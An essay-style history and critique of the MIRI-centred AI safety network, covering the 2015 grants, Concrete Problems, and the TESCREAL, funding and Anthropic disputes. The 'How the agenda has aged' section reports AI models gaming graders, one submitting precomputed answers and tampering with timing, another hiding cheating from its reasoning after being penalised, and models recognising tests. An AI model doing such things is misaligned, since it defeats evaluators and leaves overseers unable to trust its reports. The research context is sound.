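The research priorities attached to the open letter of January 2015 were much broader than MIRI's. Besides economics, law and ethics, they covered four kinds of technical work: proving that a system meets its specification, making sure it doesn't do harm despite meeting it, protecting it from attackers, and keeping it under human control once it is running. The longer-term research included MIRI's problems.

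The grants that followed were broader too. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists all 37 with their amounts, and the project summaries in the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* make it possible to sort them by subject. Some grants would fit in more than one row.

| Subject | Grants | Total | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and strategy for advanced AI | 5 | $1.79 million | 27% | Bostrom's policy research centre ($1.5 million) |
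| Reliable, secure and explainable systems | 9 | $1.56 million | 23% | Programs that notice when a situation is unfamiliar |
| Human preferences and machine ethics | 8 | $1.41 million | 21% | Learning what people want from their imperfect choices |
| Law, weapons, jobs and research ethics | 6 | $0.70 million | 11% | Human control of autonomous weapons |
| Self-improving or brain-like agents | 4 | $0.58 million | 9% | MIRI's agenda |
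| Systems of many AIs | 3 | $0.45 million | 7% | Trading programs and financial crises |
| Training in reasoning | 2 | $0.20 million | 3% | The summer programme for pupils |

The listed amounts add up to $6.7 million, a little less than the institute's stated total of $7.1 million. If Bostrom's centre is left out, research on reliable systems received 30 per cent of the money, more than any other subject.

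Only two grants clearly continued MIRI's mathematical work. Fallenstein received $250,000, and Ramana Kumar of Cambridge received $36,750 to turn the partial solutions to the successor problem into working software. Together they received about 4 per cent of the total. The programme also gave $196,650 to IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory that attacked the whole approach in its proposal, arguing that proofs about self-improving machines rest on unrealistic assumptions and end up "not proving much at all". IDSIA wanted to let a machine make small, reversible changes to itself and keep the ones that experience supported, which was close to Goertzel's 2010 plan.

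The reviewers therefore also funded work that went beyond what the network already believed. Still, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), eight of the 37 grants went to people or groups within effective altruism who would probably have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers who relabeled their existing projects as safety work without changing them. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition, thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have considered funding them itself.

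Deep learning had transformed AI by then, but only two of the published summaries of winning projects are mainly about it. One describes a Georgia Tech project to predict when a deep network will be wrong. The other describes a study of whether such networks could learn moral concepts, which received $20,000, the smallest grant of all. Together the two projects received about $142,000. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were partly to blame. The organisers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. The three-year projects averaged about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. Researchers whom Google and Facebook wanted to hire had little reason to apply for such small grants.

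### The turn to machine learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper that brought AI safety to these researchers, appeared in June 2016. Three of its six authors already had ties to the network. Dario Amodei had doubted in 2011 that ideas about "friendly" AI would apply to real systems. He had since reviewed proposals for the 2015 grants and argued for eleven, four of which won. Jacob Steinhardt had joined him in questioning MIRI's strategy in 2013 and ran the summer programme for pupils. Christiano had written about logic for MIRI and won a grant to study how a machine might act as its human operator would have wanted.

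Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the paper with turning philosophical concerns into a technical agenda, and list its five problems. The paper itself illustrates them with a cleaning robot:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: a robot that gets its reward for seeing no mess closes its eyes.
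- Scalable oversight: the robot has to learn which things to throw away without asking its owner about each one.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in a factory may be dangerous in an office.

Most of the problems in *Concrete Problems* were not new. The robot that closes its eyes is an everyday version of the program that seizes its own reward signal, and MIRI had asked how to stop a machine from having large side effects. Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had argued about distributional shift in 2013. But readers of *Concrete Problems* did not have to believe in superintelligence or learn Löb's theorem to understand why the problems mattered. A graduate student could build a small version of each one with existing software and test a proposed solution within weeks.

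MIRI moved in the same direction that year. Taylor (2016) set out a second agenda, this one for advanced machine-learning systems. Many of its eight research areas already interested the wider field. MIRI kept its earlier agenda, so for a time its research covered two different kinds of machine.

### Another explanation

The network may have had little influence on the choice of problems. Before 2012, nobody had a learning system general enough to be worth testing for the dangers that worried MIRI. Most AI researchers also modelled intelligence as maximising expected utility. Tom Dietterich, the AAAI's president, described the field's work since the 1980s as mainly about using probability to act under uncertainty. Burden et al. likewise see the safety research of the 2000s as following a wider trend in AI. On this view, any group that took up AI risk in 2005 would have written about ideal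 rational agents.

That explains a good deal, especially why the early work was theoretical, but not why the theory took the form it did. The AAAI panel of 2009 looked at the same technology and recommended research on understanding and verifying complex systems. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had published a method for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, so people could have run experiments on learning human values long before deep learning took off. Researchers who applied for grants in 2015 had the same knowledge of AI as MIRI but mostly proposed working on other problems.

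MIRI published its agenda in 2014, two years after Hinton and his students showed what neural networks could do, and a year after Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that machine learning was probably part of the fastest route to AGI. The state of the technology can explain why MIRI started with proofs and decision theory, but its recruits, small budget and friendly reviewers better explain why it still put them first.

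### How the agenda has aged

Reward hacking is the early concern that has held up best. Soares and Fallenstein cited a real example from 2002, in which a program was supposed to evolve a circuit that produced an oscillating signal. Instead, it turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers. Large trained models now do similar things. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described an OpenAI model that was supposed to make a program run faster. The model found the answer the grading software had already calculated, submitted it, and interfered with the timing.

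The prediction about punishment also looks accurate. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a model penalised for writing about cheating in its reasoning often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Later that year Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told testers it thought they were testing it. Bostrom's treacherous turn would require the ability to recognise a test. That ability makes good test results harder to trust, but it doesn't show that a model is plotting, since the model may just have read a lot about AI tests.

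Other assumptions proved less accurate. MIRI expected machines to learn values from examples, which is roughly what happened, but it also expected designers to choose the formal goal that the machine would pursue. Developers today choose how to train a model and then have to find out what the training produced. Burden et al. explain that even if training rewards exactly the right behaviour, a model may learn a different goal that happens to produce the same behaviour during training. The 2014 agenda contains little about this problem, which many safety researchers now work on.

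A small team did not build advanced AI in secret, either. The computing power behind the leading systems grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2015 and then more than doubled every year, according to a chart that Burden et al. reproduce. Only large companies and their partners could keep paying for that growth, and they sell access to the resulting systems.

The evidence against sudden jumps came partly from the network. In 2015 Katja Grace's project AI Impacts received $49,310, and one of its aims was to find out how often other technologies had advanced abruptly. It found that they rarely had. Critics also questioned whether a machine would be dangerous just because most possible goals are. Burden et al. quote the researcher Ben Garfinkel's comparison with aeroplane windows. Most combinations of open and closed windows leave at least one open, but engineers don't pick a combination at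 random. Burden et al. warn, however, that a machine's ability to deceive might improve suddenly, and that gradual progress could end just as badly. They conclude that the case for danger doesn't depend on a hard takeoff.

The work on successors and copies is harder to judge. Developers use AI models to help build and check newer ones, and many copies of a model may work side by side, so the questions are more practical than they were in 2014. But companies decide whether to trust a new model by testing it, and nobody has proved a theorem that establishes when they have tested enough. The mathematics has so far had little influence on how developers build AI, though it may prove useful for machines more capable than today's.

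MIRI no longer expects its research to solve the problem in time. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical work, to seek an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Roytburg and Miller write that Yudkowsky now believes any superintelligence made with current methods will be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction.

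## What and whom the network overlooked

MIRI made policy its priority more than twenty-three years after its founding. Critics see the delay as part of a wider problem. They say the people who worried about AI ignored the harm computers were already doing, neglected politics, recruited from a narrow group and let too few outsiders check their work.

Omissions are hard to judge because any small group leaves out nearly everything. A fair test is whether its members could have seen the problem at the time and had a reason to work on it.

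### Harm from systems already in use

By 2013, public evidence showed that ordinary software could treat people unjustly. That year Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found that searching for a name more common among black Americans was more likely to bring up an advert suggesting that the person had an arrest record. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the same year how extensively intelligence agencies were collecting the world's communications.

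Discrimination and surveillance had little influence on what the network studied. MIRI's 2014 agenda is about future machines. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants covered a much wider range of topics, but neither of these was a main one. Bostrom even feared that nearer-term subjects would crowd out longer-term ones.

MIRI had reasonable grounds for not studying discrimination. It had few staff and little money, and other people were better placed to do the work. There was also no established field of AI ethics for it to ignore. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) reports that AI safety and AI ethics both took shape as fields only from the mid-2010s, when companies were putting AI systems into wide use. The 2009 AAAI panel, which had far more expertise, also left discrimination out of its main near-term worries, which were malware, legal liability and machines that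 appear to care about people.

The defence works less well for the 2015 grants, which were supposed to make AI "robust and beneficial" in general. The network also missed evidence it could have used. Sweeney's result may have come from software that had learned to show whichever advert people clicked on most. If so, the software was doing what its owners had asked, with a result they had not intended. That would be a real case of a badly chosen goal, a problem MIRI was then explaining with hypothetical machines built to make diamonds.

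Safety and ethics researchers would describe that case differently. As Roytburg and Miller explain, a safety researcher tends to blame the goal. An ethics researcher tends to blame a society whose inequalities the machine has learned and now spreads more widely, and asks whose interests the goal served. Both descriptions could be right, but the first suggests a better training method, while the second suggests regulation and a say for the people affected.

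Roytburg and Miller also measured how separate the two groups are now. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. They found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorships stayed within one group, and that 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the groups.

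The division is real but probably less sharp than those figures suggest. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both lists. The two groups also collaborated internally at similar rates. About 74 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, compared with 68 per cent for ethics researchers.

Many ethics researchers complain that talk of a distant catastrophe diverts money and attention from people AI is harming now. The complaint about money is weak for the years before 2015. Tallinn had decided he couldn't make much difference to inequality, so he probably wouldn't have funded studies of biased advertising instead.

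Governments and newspapers have limited attention. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of AI at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that policymakers who listen to people talking about speculative risks have less time for problems that already have solutions they could test. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society added that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She worries that readers will mistake their views for the consensus of the field. Her worry is fair, although the magazine may have judged their influence correctly.

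In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue against defining AI safety as any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. That definition could in principle end the quarrel, since it would include Sweeney's 2013 work, but they argue that it doesn't fit how safety researchers and their organisations think and talk about their work.

### Government and politics

The network's records contain many ideas about how to program a Friendly AI but very little about laws, treaties or agencies. Bill Joy proposed treaties and inspections in 2000, but he was an outsider, and most people in the network rejected his plan. The first large grant for policy research went to Bostrom's institute in 2015.

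One explanation is that the network distrusted the state. The Extropians leaned libertarian, Vinge and Thiel both rejected bans on AI, and Frank found little interest in politics at the CFAR workshop in 2013.

The other explanation is that governments weren't interested. An official who asked AI researchers about loss of control in 2009 would have heard from the AAAI panel that experts were sceptical. Even Musk got no quick result when he asked President Obama in person for regulation in May 2015. The administration began to study AI the following year.

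Neither explanation covers everything. In June 2015 Altman and Musk had been preparing a public letter calling for regulation, but Altman chose to hold it back until their laboratory was under way. They had access and did not oppose regulation in principle, but they put building the laboratory first.

The theory of a hard takeoff probably also led people to work on a machine's goals rather than on law. If a small team could secretly build a machine that took over the world, inspectors would have little chance of finding it in time. The leading systems turned out to need enormous amounts of computing power, which governments can find much more easily than a small, secretive team.

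By its own standards, the network's most serious omission was its failure to prepare for treaties and inspections. It can be excused for not lobbying, because it lacked openings, but it could have prepared without them. MIRI justified its research by arguing that the theory might take decades to work out, so people should start long before anyone could build the machine. The same argument applies to treaties and inspections, and hiring a few lawyers or arms-control specialists would have cost no more than hiring a few logicians.

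The best reply is that early warnings to governments might have backfired, because an official who learned that superintelligence could dominate the world might have decided to build it. The danger was real. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation partly because it fears losing ground to China. This was a reason to be careful about whom to tell, but people could still have quietly worked out what a good agreement would look like.

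The network also had few allies outside technology and philosophy. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community warned of the danger before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety into political action. When Altman and Amodei warned loudly in September 2026, President Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. Nobody can know whether ten more years of coalition-building would have changed his answer.

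### Who took part

The best membership figures from the period come from the 2013 survey of LessWrong's readers, in which nearly nine in ten respondents were men and the average age was 27. A 2024 survey of effective altruists, which Forlini cites, found that 68.8 per cent were men and 75 per cent were white. Their average age was 32.4, and 70 per cent leaned left. The surveys covered different populations, so they don't show that the network became more mixed. Neither contains much information about the donors, founders and professors who had the most influence.

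The only evidence on nationality is recent. Of the 93 safety and ethics researchers who answered Bo and colleagues' survey, 85 lived in North America or Europe. The team recruited mainly through one international conference, which may have left out people who couldn't afford to travel to it.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and became one of its harshest critics, thinks this narrowness shaped what the movement wanted. Torres told Hendrix that white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley had written almost the entire vision of the future, and that they hardly ever consider in their writings what indigenous communities, Muslims, feminists or disabled people might want from it.

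A machine that kills everyone would be bad for all of these groups, so the network's membership is largely irrelevant to whether the danger exists. Membership matters more to the question of what a safe machine should do, which people in the network also discussed. Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition was supposed to give everybody a say by having the AI work out what humanity as a whole would want. But people would have had their say only through a machine's prediction of their wishes. A group whose members had more experience of others speaking for them might have objected to this sooner.

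Hanson did object, warning that many people would see such a project as an act of war. He shared Yudkowsky's sex and nationality but was an economist. There is some evidence that training still affects which questions people ask. Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers placed less value than their colleagues on studies of how people use and experience AI, and worked across disciplines less often. The network had recruited through essays about probability and logic, so its members had a narrow range of training as well as backgrounds, and the surveys can't separate the effects of the two.

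Brennan, who defends the movement, concedes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the discussion needs more "people who didn't obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16".

### Trust and outside checks

The network often expected outsiders to take important things on trust. Yudkowsky kept the AI-box conversations secret, the institute withheld some of its mathematics, and the decision theorists worked on an invitation-only mailing list. The institute's staff answered by naming their donors when Karnofsky asked for evidence that its researchers could do something difficult.

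In other ways the network was unusually open. Yudkowsky shared a blog with his best critic, and Karnofsky published his case against the institute on the institute's favourite website. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a trade-off in which researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem escaped academia's baggage but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. They kept plenty of argument, but a commenter who can find a bad step in an essay can't easily repeat an experiment or find out who paid for it.

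Ahmed began to study this community in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was giving it large sums. FTX went bankrupt later that year, and he went to prison for fraud. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues looked at four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They wanted to know how people who share moral convictions come to share methods and conclusions.

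They concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one whose recruitment and research reinforced each other. They imagined a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence* there and finds the forums. The student chooses a career in AI safety, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading papers on the same forums. Such a person could go from newcomer to professional while getting most of their ideas about the risk from one circle. Members then take the circle's assumptions into companies, universities and government.

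The description also fits the earlier network, whose LessWrong essays, visiting fellowships and 2015 summer programme for pupils worked in much the same way. But Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left other communities out of their study, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or economics. Roytburg and Miller's figures suggest that ethics researchers keep to themselves almost as much as safety researchers do.

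Someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, where they received three comments, none of which discussed the argument. One reader found the text hard to read and couldn't see its main point, the poster replied that the paper was somebody else's, and the third comment was about formatting. Three comments are weak evidence, but they are consistent with Ahmed's complaint that the community had little contact with outside perspectives.

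Ahmed's more practical concern is disclosure. Some professors used money from Bankman-Fried's foundation to free themselves from teaching, and thought of it as just another grant. After an early presentation of the research, the philosopher Molly Crockett asked whether the field had rules like those for research funded by the tobacco industry. Ahmed told Hendrix that she had instead found people on the forums advising each other to play down links to effective altruism. The problem dates back to at least 2014, when a newspaper published an article by Hawking and colleagues with notes on three of the authors that left out their ties to the institutes they were praising.

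Brennan answers such complaints by saying that every social movement tries to avoid needless controversy. This is a good defence of a movement but a poor one of researchers, because their readers need to know who paid for the work and who stands to gain from it.

Outside checks on alignment research still seem to be rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. If the ten are typical, the share of all alignment papers that cite such a check is unlikely to be above 28 per cent. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations openly. The sample is tiny, and one person did all the coding. The pilot also had no comparison group from the rest of AI, so it can't show whether alignment researchers inherited the habit of not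 citing outside checks from the early network or from computer science in general.

### The TESCREAL argument

Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias, have a more sweeping explanation for these omissions. They argue that the network belongs to a family of movements that goes back to eugenics. They call the family TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Ben Goertzel's version of cosmism includes the hope of settling space and re-engineering the universe. Longtermists hold that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

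In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says the acronym TESCREAL began as a way to save space, because explaining each person's many connections made their paper unmanageable. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, knew Goertzel well, shared offices with effective altruists and helped to found longtermism.

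Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the 2024 paper, whose historical argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Early eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. In the twentieth century, some of them developed transhumanism, the idea of using technology to go beyond the human species altogether.
2. Genetic engineering and other new technologies later made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation, and by the 1990s a second wave of eugenicists had taken up these methods.
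3. The other movements grew out of transhumanism or overlap with it. They share members, a belief that the future holds either paradise or doom, and a preoccupation with intelligence and IQ.
4. People from these movements founded and paid for the leading AGI companies, so eugenic ideals now drive the race to build AGI.

There is good evidence that the later movements were connected. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the Singularity Institute's first donors all came through the Extropians list, and introductions made through the network helped DeepMind find its first large investor. But people who share intellectual origins can still have different goals.

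Brennan makes this point with two men whom Gebru and Torres both place in the family. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI is to blame for the deaths of sick and hungry people it could have saved. The two men share some assumptions, such as that AI will largely determine the future and that nothing about human minds is unique. Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions that a medieval peasant would find remarkable, such as that citizens should choose their leaders. Knowing those assumptions helps a newcomer follow the parties' arguments, but it doesn't tell you what either party will do in office.

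Torres says that accelerationists and "doomers" imagine the same paradise and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. This is true of Yudkowsky, who has never given up his hopes for a transhuman future. But that disagreement matters a great deal in practice, because it leads some people to build AGI and others to campaign against it.

The family tree also leaves out people who came to worry about AI in other ways. Turing was worried in 1951, four decades before the Extropians list began in 1991. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener warned of the "catastrophe" of machines dominating people. Martin Rees did not believe in the Singularity but helped found an institute that studied the danger.

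The fourth step is the weakest. Torres told Hendrix that AGI would almost certainly not be under discussion today if these ideologies had never existed. But the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop already aimed at human-level intelligence, Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens, and big companies did not need an ideology to bid for Hinton's team. The history supports a narrower claim, that the network affected who founded DeepMind and OpenAI and when. Gebru and Torres also accept that many people who work on AGI reject these views or have never heard of them.

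On discrimination, they quote offensive statements by prominent members and point to support for Charles Murray, a writer notorious for his claims about race and IQ. Brennan's essay leaves this charge largely unanswered. The quotations are good evidence about the people who wrote them, but it would take a survey to show that such attitudes are widespread and more common among members than among other programmers or academics.

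Gebru and Torres's best argument, which doesn't depend on ancestry, is that nobody can show that a system meant to do everything is safe, because nobody can design adequate tests for it. Engineers can test a machine that diagnoses one disease because they know what it is for. Yudkowsky had similarly warned Steinhardt in 2013 that test results apply only to cases like the ones tested. He concluded that people needed a theory of safe AGI, while Gebru and Torres conclude that people should build well-defined systems instead.

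### Origins and truth

Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks many of the same people. Becker, a science writer, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that he once believed in a future in space himself. He thought these thinkers had no idea what they were talking about, and it scared him that people took them seriously.

According to Karpf in *Book Review*, Becker traces Kurzweil's wish to conquer death to the early loss of his father, and also argues that Kurzweil misread the growth of computing power because every exponential trend comes to an end. The loss of his father explains why Kurzweil might want to believe in the Singularity, but only the argument about computing power gives a reason to think he is wrong, and it doesn't depend on his personal history.

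This objection works better against Kurzweil than against people who worry about AI, because a trend can end after machines have already overtaken us, and I. J. Good's argument doesn't rely on hardware improving forever.

The movement's defenders sometimes make the same mistake in reverse. One reader posted notes to the Effective Altruism Forum on Becker's *More Everything Forever* and introduced the book as the "now familiar leftist critique". Becker's politics may explain why he wrote the book, but they don't show that he is wrong about exponential trends.

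An idea's origins can reveal assumptions that nobody thought to question. The usual definition of existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Torres points out that Bostrom's first paper on the subject defined the risk in terms of transhumanism. Someone from the Extropians list might find it obvious that humanity's potential includes becoming something quite different from human beings. Many other people would disagree, and the definition doesn't specify who should decide.

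Torres goes further and calls these thinkers "pro-extinctionists". On Torres's reading, they count our descendants as part of humanity, so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without what they would call human extinction. Some people in AI seem to welcome such a future. In an interview posted by Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun describes a man who thought that superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than people did, but she doesn't believe that most people in AI laboratories agree. Musk says that he fell out with Larry Page over this question. Anyone who dislikes the part about potential can leave it out without affecting Yudkowsky's warning that a machine might kill everyone.

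### The dispute over money and influence in 2026

Venkatesh Rao started a blog at about the same time as Overcoming Bias began, and the two blogs shared many readers. In *EA Safety* (2026), Rao recalls that he and the rationalists used to find each other mostly harmless. He now thinks, as do many other critics, that the rationalists have become too big and consequential to ignore.

Much of the dispute is about Anthropic. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, written as the company prepared to go public, Torres (2026) called it "basically an EA organization" and Dario Amodei one of the very first effective altruists. Amodei was certainly in the circle early, but on Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in 2011, Amodei was the sceptic about Friendly AI. We can't infer what he believed in 2011, let alone what he believes now, from whom he talked to then.

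Torres also expects the share sale to bring the movement billions of dollars, which is a stronger reason for concern. Safety groups that live on donations from Anthropic's shareholders would benefit from the company's success, and might hesitate to call for rules that would hurt it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that others should take the lead. The conflict of interest is older than Anthropic, since Tallinn and Thiel funded warnings about AI while they owned parts of DeepMind.

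Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) accuses effective altruists of promising to help distant strangers and then increasingly giving their money to one another. The 2015 grants are a small precedent, since some went to people or groups within the movement. This may be innocent, because most of the qualified people in a small field know each other. Brennan adds that the movement's large funders still divide their money between people alive today and future generations.

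Effective altruists who work at AI companies can argue that someone has to make the strongest models safe, and that outsiders can't do it because they don't have the models. This is a good argument as long as insiders can object and win, but what happened to DeepMind's ethics board gives reason to doubt that they can.

Williams thinks the movement is too close to the AI industry to stop it, while officials in the Trump administration say it is getting in the way of American AI. Forlini quotes a post by the Department of War, "Americanism, not effective altruism", and reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military. She describes the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. In a Politico poll she cites, 63 per cent of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate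 risk of destroying humanity.
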